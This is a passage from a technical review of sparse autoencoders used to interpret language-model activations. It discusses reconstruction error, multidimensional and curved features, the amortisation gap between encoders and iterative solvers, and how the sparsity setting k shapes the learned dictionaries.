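The autoencoder's remainder may also be much larger than e. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless data from 4,096 random atoms, with 40 active at a time and the same d as before. Every input had an exact sparse code, yet TopK left 0.447 of the squared length unexplained. This was partly because the true coefficients had both signs, but AbsTopK, which allows both, still left 0.318. A variant with a five-step encoder and a penalty on overlapping atoms left only 0.001. The remainder can therefore be large even when the data are perfectly sparse. On Pythia-160M, however, the same variant still left 0.148. Either 4,096 atoms are too few for Pythia, or training did not find the right ones, or Pythia's activations are less sparse than the artificial data.

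### What the remainder contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remainder directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran released autoencoders on about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 of these vectors to predict the autoencoder's error from x, then tested the maps on the rest.

A linear function of x predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, except in the first and last few layers. Gaussian noise of constant strength could not produce this result, because its squared length varies little and no linear function of x predicts the variation. The error is therefore larger on some kinds of text than on others. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

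Predictions of the whole error vector were less accurate, explaining 15% to 72% of its variance depending on the autoencoder. This is weaker evidence of structure because x partly predicts any noise it contains, especially in directions where the features contribute little.

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the vector linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, they compared autoencoders of increasing width that had about the same number of active atoms. The linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, as expected if it contained features that the smaller dictionaries lacked. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If it stays constant at larger widths, adding atoms at a fixed k will never bring the remainder close to zero.

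They then tested whether the two parts of the error differ in kind, using a 16,000-atom autoencoder for which the parts were about equally large. New autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained. Atoms learned from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These modest differences fit the view that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but they don't show that it contains none.

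When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy solver, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. This suggests that a poor encoder isn't the main source of the nonlinear error. The nonlinear error did fall when autoencoders used more active atoms, so some of it may come from features too weak to be among the k largest. A sparse model with a larger s could include these features.

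### Features that are active on most inputs

The atoms that fire on a large share of tokens do not fit a sparse code, but they could be a side effect of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests this by removing the subspace they span from the activations and training a new autoencoder on what is left. Dense atoms should reappear if training produces them regardless of the data, but removing the subspace suppressed them, which suggests that the dense directions belong to the language model. The paper links some of them to a token's position, its part of speech, or the letters likely to come next.

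A few dense features do limited harm to the theory. If m of them are active on every input, they raise s by m. One can also remove them before looking for a sparse code. Let P be the projection that deletes the dense subspace. Then

Px = PDz + Pe,

and only the sparse features still contribute to Px. IHT can run on this equation with the projected atoms, provided that they satisfy its conditions. Engels and colleagues suggest something similar for autoencoders, a separate low-rank channel for dense components. Without one, a strong dense component that the dictionary represents badly adds to e on nearly every input.

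### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more than the single direction the sparse model gives them. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. By this definition, latitude and longitude would be two features if they were independent. A point on a circle is a single two-dimensional feature, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

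To find such features, they grouped the atoms of existing autoencoders by cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three of the 1,000 groups placed days, months and years in circles. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a question about that other day. The circle therefore carries most of the information about the day that the model uses for this task. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable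 examples, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

A two-dimensional feature still has an exact sparse code, because any point in its plane is a combination of two perpendicular atoms. The feature uses two of the k places instead of one. But any other perpendicular pair in the same plane works equally well, so the support that generated x is partly a matter of convention. Recovering it gives as much information about the chosen dictionary as about the model.

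An autoencoder can also save a place by covering the circle with many atoms and using one at a time. With m evenly spaced atoms, no point is more than θ = π/m radians from the nearest atom, and the average share of squared length left unexplained is

½ − sin(2θ)/(4θ).

The remainder is 12% with five atoms and 0.8% with twenty. It would also shrink if the new atoms represented missing features, so we cannot tell from falling reconstruction error whether they do.

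### Curved surfaces and flat patches

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) extend this to curved surfaces in general, which they call manifolds. In their model, each active concept contributes a point on its own surface, and x is the sum of these points. Few concepts are active at once, so the model is still sparse. It reduces to the usual sparse model if every surface is a ray.

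If a surface lies in a subspace of q dimensions, q atoms that span the subspace can represent it. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse solver uses such a group consistently when reconstruction is good and μ is below 1/(2q − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. Twenty atoms spread around a circle overlap far too much to meet this condition. Each one responds to a different region of the circle, and together they cover it. An atom that fires for temperatures between 15 and 20 degrees might look like a separate feature, even though that range depends on how training divided the surface.

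On artificial data with known surfaces in 128 dimensions, autoencoders with 512 atoms came closest to using compact groups of atoms when k was about 4. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that some atoms responded to narrow regions, while others duplicated each other over wide ones. They suggest this mixture could explain why separate training runs learn different atoms, since several tilings can represent a surface equally well. Nelson and colleagues also describe autoencoders as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches, and their theory does not require each patch to be a concept.

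Bhalla and colleagues report that moving an activation from one weekday's average to the next changes the output smoothly, and they take this as evidence for continuous surfaces. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the weekday circle more closely in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a closed curve through the seven days' average activations and moved the activation along it in equal steps. At layer 28, near the output, the model's predictions changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2 they changed in jumps, shifting little near each day and rapidly between days.

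They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Adding a time of day to a sentence moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally long move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. In prompts that were uncertain between two days, the activation moved inwards along one day's radius and did not settle between the two.

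In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, so they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius and left seven distinct clusters. The context had mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together, as one would expect if x is a sum of separate contributions.

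The weekday circle, a standard example of a continuous feature, thus looks more like seven atoms with varying strengths. This supports the sparse model but not the conditions on D. If the seven atoms lay exactly in a plane at equal angles, neighbours would have inner product 0.62, and δ₃ would be at least 1. Days are discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour or temperature. Gupta and colleagues add that researchers do not yet fully understand why models are less sensitive in some regions of activation space than in others.

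### Neighbouring patches of an image

Even if each activation has a sparse code, the codes for different activations may depend on one another. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) points out that ordinary autoencoders do not account for this. A vision model divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. Shuffling the patches leaves an autoencoder's loss unchanged, so the loss does not favour describing neighbouring patches of grass with the same atom.

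Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, keeps the sparse linear model but splits each patch's code into two parts. A penalty pushes the first part to be similar to the codes of neighbouring patches, and the second part represents local detail. They compared it with ordinary autoencoders on artificial images with known concepts, varying how smooth and how localized the concepts were. In all 300 comparisons using TopK, the spatial version recovered the concepts better but reconstructed the activations worse.

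For TopK on DINOv2 activations, the spatial penalty improved how well the best single atom detects each labelled kind of object or region, from 57.5% to 65.4% of what a trained linear classifier achieves. Reconstruction again got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail.

IHT processes each activation separately too, but its theorems also cover sparse codes that vary smoothly across an image. The difficulty arises when the remainder is large, because many different codes then reconstruct x almost equally well, and the one with the lowest error may not contain the right atoms. Information from neighbouring patches can then help choose among them.

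### The case for sparse codes

Supporters of the sparse model start from the observation that a network's representation of two things together is often close to the sum of its representations of each. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the first two representations was close to the third. Over ten such examples, the summed representations matched significantly better than a baseline, but summed pixels did not.

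Klindt and colleagues combine this with two bodies of theory. Identifiability theory shows that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify data represents the underlying variables linearly. If few of these variables are active at once, compressed sensing can then recover them even when they outnumber the dimensions of the network's representation. They also cite interpretability results, such as a 2012 study of word vectors in which a measure of how well people could make sense of the dimensions rose from 46% to 92% when sparse codes replaced singular value decomposition.

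This is good evidence that representations are at least partly additive and that sparse codes are useful. But additivity doesn't imply that only a few terms are active or that the remainder is small, and the identifiability theorem assumes an idealized network.

Peng and colleagues treat the sparse model as a scientific hypothesis to be judged by its predictions. They postulate that every activation is exactly a nonnegative sparse combination of fixed atoms (e = 0), and prove that these atoms are then essentially unique if the data contain enough combinations. They acknowledge that such a strong conclusion might be seen as a reason to doubt the postulate. But some predictions that follow from it can be checked without knowing the true atoms. For instance, many features of small autoencoders should persist in larger ones, and autoencoders trained on different texts should share the features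 that are common in both.

To test the second prediction, they trained autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on vectors that two models produced from five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in an autoencoder trained on another collection. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the figure was usually close to zero and never above 15%. Arbitrary tilings of curved surfaces should agree less often than the atoms did. The result is weaker evidence if the data cluster at particular points on a surface, as the weekdays do, because different training runs could then place atoms at the same points.

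The postulate also implies that a large enough dictionary, with a suitable k and encoder, should leave almost no remainder. The constant nonlinear error that Engels, Smith and Tegmark measured in Gemma 2 is evidence against this, but they kept the number of active atoms near 60 as the dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 across their range of dictionary sizes, so the two experiments do not directly contradict each other.

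## Does a better sparse solver recover better features from the same dictionary?

A single encoder pass can select false atoms or miss true ones even when the dictionary is correct. If this were a trained autoencoder's only fault, a user could keep its dictionary and run an iterative solver on each input instead. Mencattini and colleagues write that using one fixed encoder avoids a separate optimisation for every activation but may return a worse sparse code. Researchers call this loss the amortisation gap, because the work of training the encoder is spread over all later inputs. In 2025, Klindt and colleagues called closing the gap crucial for further progress, but experiments have given conflicting results on how much it would help.

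### Why one pass cannot be exact

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a linear encoder followed by a ReLU must have an amortisation gap when n exceeds d and at least two features can be active at once. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Let M = W_encD, so that an input x = Dz gives the outputs Mz before the ReLU. Suppose the encoder returns every nonnegative code exactly. When only feature i is active, with strength a, output i is Mᵢᵢa. This must equal a, so Mᵢᵢ = 1. When feature j is also active, with strength b, output i becomes a + Mᵢⱼb. This must still equal a, so Mᵢⱼ = 0. The same holds for every pair, so M is the identity matrix, which has rank n. But M has rank at most d, because x has only d entries, so this is impossible when n is larger than d.

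The published proof allows coefficients of either sign, and the encoder only has to recover their absolute values. The proof omits encoder biases, but O'Neill and colleagues say the result extends to encoders with biases.

The contradiction depends on enough pairs of features occurring together. If only one feature is active at a time, there may be no gap. For example, if three atoms lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and also serve as the encoder rows, an input of length a along one atom gives the outputs a, −a/2 and −a/2, and the ReLU removes the two negative values. Likewise, if features i and j never occur together, exact recovery only requires Mᵢⱼ to be zero or negative.

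O'Neill and colleagues leave TopK autoencoders to future work, but the same argument applies to them. TopK passes the values it selects through unchanged, so exact recovery of all codes with one or two active features again forces M to be the identity. This rules out exact coefficients for every code, but a TopK encoder could still select the right atoms every time. A least-squares fit on those atoms would then correct the coefficients.

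The proof gives no size for the gap, but the rank of M also yields an average. Suppose that the encoder always selects the right s atoms, that every support is equally likely, and that the coefficients are independent with mean zero and equal variance. By the rank argument behind the Welch bound, the other s − 1 active atoms add interference to each output with an average squared size, relative to a coefficient, of at least

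c = (s − 1)(n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

Slightly shrinking all the outputs reduces the loss to c/(1 + c). For d = 768, n = 4,096 and s = 40, this is 4% of the code's squared length. A much larger loss at these sizes must come from wrong supports or imperfect training.

O'Neill and colleagues stress that their result concerns exact recovery in the worst case. It is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder close to the true dictionary recovers most codes drawn from a suitable distribution. It doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or steps.

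### What a solver gains when the dictionary is known

O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders on small artificial problems (n = 16, d = 8, s = 3). They matched each learned feature with a true one, correlated the strengths of each pair across many inputs, and averaged the correlations. A score of 1 is perfect. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary one, and optimising the code separately for each input scored higher still.

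Most of this advantage disappeared when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Per-input optimisation on the autoencoder's own dictionary scored about the same as the encoder. Sparse coding, which solves for the codes throughout training, scored over 10% higher than either, and its dictionary was also about 10% better than the autoencoder's.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 small and had a language model describe a sample of atoms from each. The median score for how well these descriptions predicted new activations was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both an ordinary ReLU encoder and sparse coding with 100 solver steps per batch. The method with the most thorough solver therefore did not have the most interpretable atoms in this comparison, but they suspect that they trained the sparse coding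 model poorly.

### Replacing the encoder after training

Barin-Pacela, Klindt and colleagues tested the replacement on inputs unlike the training data. Each of their artificial codes has a few active features, usually ten, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random matrix with fewer rows than columns maps the code to x without noise. Whenever feature 1 is active, the other active features come from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. An encoder can learn to infer feature 1 partly from the features that usually accompany it, which fails on the test data.

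Their solver, FISTA, minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Like IHT, it alternates gradient steps with thresholding, but it uses soft thresholding, which moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any that would cross it. It also adds momentum to speed up convergence. Because the problem is convex, it reaches the same answer after enough iterations whether it starts from zero or from the encoder's code.

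They ran FISTA on the true dictionary, on each autoencoder's frozen dictionary, and on a dictionary they learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates. They used the same kind of recovery score as O'Neill and colleagues.

| Codes computed by | Dictionary | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA | true | at least 0.95, or 0.83 on held-out combinations |
| FISTA | learned with FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features |
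| FISTA | autoencoder's, frozen | roughly 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Autoencoder's encoder | autoencoder's | roughly 0.15 to 0.4 |

With the true dictionary, the problem was solvable at every size they tried, but replacing the encoder on a frozen dictionary left most of the gap. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. With 5,000 features, the learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. Correcting the atoms' lengths didn't help, because the error was in their directions. Refitting the coefficients by least squares on the encoder's support made the scores worse.

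A solver can't correct wrong atoms, because their errors act as noise. If each learned atom has cosine similarity c with its true atom, and the errors of different atoms point in unrelated directions, then even the right support leaves about 1 − c² of the squared length of x unexplained. This is 91% for c = 0.3 and 14% for c = 0.93. The IHT bound starts to be informative below 6%, which requires c above 0.97.

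FISTA helped somewhat when Barin-Pacela and colleagues tuned λ. With 5,000 features, the best λ raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some designs, which was still far below the score with the true dictionary.

TopK was an exception to the overall result. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary scored about 0.87 on held-out combinations. But only 49% of the atoms its encoder selected were correct. In a separate experiment, also with 100 features, the encoder's score levelled off at roughly 0.35 to 0.45 even on familiar combinations. So for a small TopK autoencoder, replacing the encoder appears to recover much of what the encoder misses.

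The paper gives conflicting accounts of TopK at larger sizes. The main discussion reports that TopK's advantage disappears and that only 3% of its selected atoms are correct with 5,000 features, but a figure caption reports that its average cosine similarity stays above 0.9 at every size.

The collapse at large sizes may also reflect a shortage of data. The experiments that vary the number of features use 5,000 training inputs. With 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appears in only about ten inputs. In the 100-feature problem, dictionary learning with FISTA scored about 0.5 when each feature appeared ten times and 0.98 when each appeared 100 times. More data was not enough for the TopK and ReLU autoencoders, which scored below 0.5 with 100 features even when trained on 100,000 inputs.

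A more flexible encoder can also fail on new combinations of features. In a problem with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the encoder an extra layer of 256 units. It recovered the combinations it was trained on almost perfectly, but assigned every input from the held-out combination to features that had occurred together in training. An encoder can therefore have a large amortisation gap outside its training distribution even if it has almost none within it.

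### Frozen dictionaries and language models

The true codes of language models are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could label texts from each method's codes. On eight classification datasets, the average accuracy was:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from FISTA and its own dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Codes from an autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
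| Activation vectors | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. On Pythia, the margin is about as large as the uncertainty in the accuracy obtained from the activation vectors. In both comparisons, the dictionary changes along with the solver, so the gain could come from either. The test also contains no held-out combinations of features, because no public benchmark provides them for natural text.

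Mendoza-Smith kept the dictionary fixed and compared the trained encoder with a one-shot version of orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which selects all its atoms at once and then fits their coefficients by least squares. In an autoencoder whose atoms each have seven nonzero entries, one-shot OMP chose about 82% of the same atoms as the encoder and lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. Mendoza-Smith attributes this gain to the fitted coefficients. The argument about TopK shows that a single pass must get the coefficients wrong. Engels and colleagues obtained a similarly small gain with gradient pursuit.

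Such gains show that the dictionary can reconstruct more of the input than the encoder's code does, but not that the new code is closer to the true one. A solver that minimises reconstruction error will also use wrong atoms when they lower that error.

### Running several steps during training

Nelson and colleagues build the iterations into the encoder, so that the dictionary trains together with a better solver. Starting from z = 0, their encoder repeats

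z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

five times, where S is a learned matrix with n rows and n columns. If S = I − DᵀD and W = Dᵀ, this is exactly IHT applied to x − b. Training is free to choose other matrices. The design adapts a 2010 proposal by Gregor and LeCun for learning the matrices of an iterative solver.

They trained several autoencoders of each design from different random starts, using the artificial data described earlier and activations from two models. They then matched up the atoms and measured agreement between supports as the number of shared atoms divided by the number that appear in either support. They also ran full OMP on every learned dictionary. Full OMP adds one atom at a time and refits all the coefficients after each addition. The last two rows for each dataset include their penalty on overlapping atoms.

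| Data and encoder | Reconstruction error | Agreement, own encoder | Agreement, OMP | Similarity of atoms between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial: TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| Artificial: AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Artificial: AbsTopK, penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Artificial: five steps, penalty | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M: TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
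| Pythia-160M: AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M: AbsTopK, penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M: five steps, penalty | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |

On the artificial data, the one-pass AbsTopK encoder is clearly the weak part. Its agreement of 0.487 means that two runs share about 26 of their 40 active atoms. With OMP on the same dictionaries, they share about 38. Interference explains much of this gap. When the encoder rows are the random atoms themselves, the interference in each output is typically 0.23 times the size of a coefficient, and with 4,056 inactive atoms, some will outrank true ones and be selected among the top 40.

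Running five steps during training removes nearly all the disagreement and reconstruction error. This works even though no dictionary of this shape can meet the condition under which Shen and Li prove that IHT halves its error at every step. It also improves the dictionary, raising the similarity between runs from 0.933 to 0.999.

The TopK result shows that a solver can do little with a poor dictionary. TopK had only half the atoms a nonnegative code needs to represent signed coefficients, and OMP raised its agreement only from 0.113 to 0.172.

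On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder again has the lowest error, but its features are less stable. Agreement is 0.375, or about 22 shared atoms, compared with 0.526, or about 28, for the one-pass encoder trained with the same penalty. The dictionaries are also less alike. The pattern is the same on DINOv2, the vision model, where error falls from 0.237 to 0.191 and agreement from 0.585 to 0.356.

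OMP's results agree less across dictionaries than the trained encoders' results do, for every design on both models. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign of poorly conditioned dictionaries, since a solver should do at least as well as an encoder when sparse codes are well separated. Their penalty on overlapping atoms supports this reading, because it raises OMP's agreement on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472 even though the dictionaries become slightly less alike. But OMP may also be unstable because it is greedy. If two atoms fit almost equally well at an early step, a small difference between dictionaries can determine which one OMP picks, and that affects its later choices.

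The lower error did not bring clear benefits in use either. When Nelson and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with reconstructions, the language model's prediction loss was 3.906 with the five-step design and 3.974 with TopK. Accuracy in detecting known concepts was nearly the same, at 0.908 and 0.909 respectively. In a test of whether deleting features can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier, the five-step design scored 0.293 and TopK scored 0.381.

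With 4,096 atoms, the extra steps lengthened training by only 10% to 15%. However, S has n² entries, which is nearly 17 million at this size and would be 4.3 billion with 65,536 atoms.

### Encoders that select one atom at a time

*Matching pursuit*, an older greedy algorithm, avoids the matrix S. It selects the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest, adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient, subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual, and repeats. Costa and colleagues use this procedure as an encoder with no weights of its own, called MP-SAE, and train the dictionary through its steps.

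Once the algorithm has subtracted an atom, overlap with that atom no longer raises other atoms' inner products with the residual. In the earlier four-atom example, matching pursuit finds the exact code in two steps. But the coefficients can still be wrong, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out. Suppose two atoms have inner product 0.5, and x = d₁ + 0.8d₂. Matching pursuit selects d₁ with coefficient 1.4, because the overlap with d₂ adds 0.4, and then selects d₂ with coefficient 0.6. The coefficient of d₁ should now fall, but MP-SAE only adds the atom with the largest signed inner product at each step and has no way to reduce a coefficient or remove an atom. OMP would refit both coefficients and get 1 and 0.8, and IHT can also lower coefficients.

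With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed MNIST digits better than four one-pass designs at every sparsity level Costa and colleagues tested. With k fixed at 10, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other designs levelled off. Its dictionary was more coherent than theirs, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Early steps tended to pick atoms that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes.

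This suggests that the encoder influences which dictionary the model learns. Training with a one-pass encoder pushes overlapping atoms apart. Matching pursuit tolerates overlap between atoms that could represent the same part of an input, so training with it can keep several similar atoms.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, MP-SAE was the only design that preserved both the overlaps between sibling features and the separation between parent and child features in artificial data. Such data favour a method that fits the parent feature before the child. MP-SAE and the other designs learn different dictionaries, so neither paper isolates the effect of the solver on a fixed dictionary.

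### Encoder, dictionary or optimisation

O'Neill and colleagues blame the encoder, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary, and Nelson and colleagues blame optimisation for the instability that remains on real activations. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies introduce the better solver at different stages. A solver used during training also changes the dictionary's atoms. One added after training can only use the atoms it is given, so it helps a great deal with the AbsTopK dictionary in Nelson and colleagues' artificial data and very little with atoms that point in the wrong directions.

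This is because the gradient of the reconstruction loss moves each selected atom towards the residual, in proportion to that atom's coefficient, and leaves the unselected atoms unchanged. When the encoder selects a false atom, the update therefore pulls that atom towards features it doesn't represent, while any true atoms the encoder missed get no update. A poor final dictionary may thus result from a poor encoder during training. The frozen-dictionary experiments show where the error is after training, but they can't show what caused it.

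The artificial data also differ. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use nonnegative coefficients, which suit TopK, and at 100 features TopK learns the best dictionary of the autoencoders they test. Nelson and colleagues use signed coefficients, which TopK cannot represent with the atoms available, and TopK does worst on their data. They also train on about 82 million artificial inputs, so each feature is active about 800,000 times. In the largest comparisons by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, each feature appears only ten times, which makes any dictionary much harder to learn, even with a good solver.

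The two groups also measure different things. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare codes with the truth, whereas Nelson and colleagues compare one training run with another. If the true code is unique, disagreement between two runs means at least one is wrong. But runs can also agree because they share a mistake, as simple encoders would if they all overlooked the same weak feature. The fall in agreement on Pythia therefore doesn't prove that the five-step codes are less accurate than the one-pass codes.

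Nelson and colleagues infer an optimisation problem because their five-step encoder reconstructs best but is unstable, although they add that 4,096 atoms may be too few. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations have no single best sparse description. Even the five-step autoencoder leaves far more of the activations unexplained than of the artificial data, so several dictionaries may reconstruct them about equally well. Perfect optimisation could then still return a different dictionary each time, and a more flexible encoder would increase the number of such dictionaries.

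## What happens when k is wrong while the dictionary is being learned?

The best argument for applying the IHT guarantees to autoencoders is that the guarantees are uniform. If D satisfies the theorem's condition for a given k, the bound holds for every code with at most k nonzero entries. If some tokens have 10 active features and others have 60, a user can set k to 60 for every token. The codes for the 10-feature tokens then start with false atoms, but without noise the false coefficients shrink to zero as IHT runs. A larger k makes the condition on D stricter but doesn't change the answer IHT converges to.

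This argument takes D as given. In an autoencoder, k also limits the codes during training, which adjusts the atoms to minimize error under that limit. A wrong k can therefore change the atoms themselves, as well as the number used in each code.

### Too few active atoms

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* on artificial data with known features. Their main toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features fire with random correlations, and an average of 11 are active per input. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the b·k largest encoder outputs across a batch of b inputs, so k is the average number kept per input.

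With k = 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. With k = 5, every atom mixed pieces of several correlated features, and the atoms for common features were affected most. With k = 18, some atoms were mixtures, but many were correct.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran the true dictionary at k = 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. The mixing was therefore not a failure of optimisation, since training had found atoms that give a lower error at k = 5 than the true features do.

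A case with two features, simplified from one of their proofs, shows why. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular and of length one. Each is on half the time, independently of the other and always with strength 1. The autoencoder has two atoms and k = 1, and its encoder rows equal its atoms. If the atoms are f₁ and f₂, the autoencoder fails only when both features are on, because it can then reconstruct only one of them. Now keep d₂ = f₂ but rotate the other atom towards f₂ by an angle θ:

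d₁ = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂.

Rotating by θ raises the squared error from 0 to sin²θ when only f₁ is on, and lowers it from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ when both are on. For small θ, the increase is about θ² and the decrease is about 2θ, so a small enough rotation always reduces the total error. The best angle here is 31.7 degrees.

| Input, each 25% likely | Squared error, true atoms | Squared error, d₁ rotated |
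|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ | 0 | 0.28 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 0.11 |
| average | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The rotation also makes the dictionary more coherent, raising the inner product of the two atoms from 0 to 0.53. If f₁ and f₂ occur together only a tenth as often as f₁ occurs alone, the best angle falls to 5.7 degrees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for plain TopK with perpendicular features, encoder rows equal to the atoms and no offset. Suppose that on some inputs feature i makes the top k while feature j is active but misses it. Tilting atom i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to ε, and changes the error on all other inputs only in proportion to ε². The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the loss, and gradient descent will leave it even if training starts there. Such a pair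 of features exists whenever some inputs have more than k active features.

The theorem predicts mixing for any features that occur together, but in their experiments with a smaller model, only correlated features mixed. The model had five features, with two active on average. They started from the true atoms and lowered the average k from 2 to 1.8. When four of the features were positively correlated with the fifth, the atoms for those four each gained a positive component of the fifth. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative too. In a language model, an atom for French poetry might then contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

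The offset and the selection rule probably account for the difference. The theorem has no offset, but the trained autoencoders do, and an offset can supply the average contribution of a feature that the code misses. Tilting atom i towards feature j then helps only if the missed part of j tends to be larger than average when atom i fires. BatchTopK keeps or drops a feature mainly according to its own strength, so tilting does not help when features are independent. Plain TopK keeps only k features on each input, so a feature is more likely to be dropped when others are active. In the two-feature example, rotating d₁ slightly still helps after we add the best offset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK but expect their results to carry over. However, plain TopK may mix features that BatchTopK would keep separate.

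### Too many active atoms

When k is too high, the true dictionary can still reach the lowest possible loss, but so can others. Take the same two features, with one active on average, and consider the atoms

d₁ = f₁ and d₂ = (f₂ − ½f₁)/1.118.

The second atom is wrong, but f₂ = ½d₁ + 1.118d₂, so these atoms still reconstruct every input exactly with nonnegative coefficients. Atom d₁ fires whenever either feature is on, so this dictionary uses 1.25 atoms per input on average, compared with 1 for the true dictionary. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average k of 1 can't use that many. If the average k is 1.25 or more, the reconstruction loss is zero for both dictionaries.

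Setting k too low therefore pushes training away from the true atoms, while setting it too high only stops pushing training towards them. This would explain what happened when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed k while training on the 50-feature model. When they started at 20 and gradually lowered k to 11, the autoencoder learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised k to 11, many atoms were still wrong at the end. The dictionary learned at low k seems to be a local minimum that training can't fully escape, so a user who is unsure of k should start too high rather than too low.

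Plain TopK may have no single correct k, because the number of active features can vary between inputs. If the 50 features fired independently, that number would typically differ from its average by nearly three. With k = 11, many inputs would then have more than 11 active features, which rewards mixing, and many others would have fewer, which leaves spare places. Raising k to the largest s in the data removes the reward for mixing but leaves more spare places on all the other inputs. IHT with a known dictionary avoids this trade-off because spare places cannot change the atoms.

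### Choosing k without knowing the features

Mixing puts the same feature into many atoms, so the average similarity between atoms in the toy models was lowest at the correct k. If atom i contains an amount γᵢ of some shared feature and the atoms are otherwise perpendicular, atoms i and j have inner product γᵢγⱼ. A user can therefore train autoencoders at several values of k and compare the average similarity between atoms in each, without knowing any true feature.

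Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with 32,768 atoms. They also checked the results against more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a known property from a few atoms. On Llama, the similarity had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low k but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher k. In both models, probing accuracy peaked at a k of about 200, just above the point where similarity starts to rise. Most of the openly released autoencoders they surveyed keep fewer than 100 atoms active, which they consider too few.

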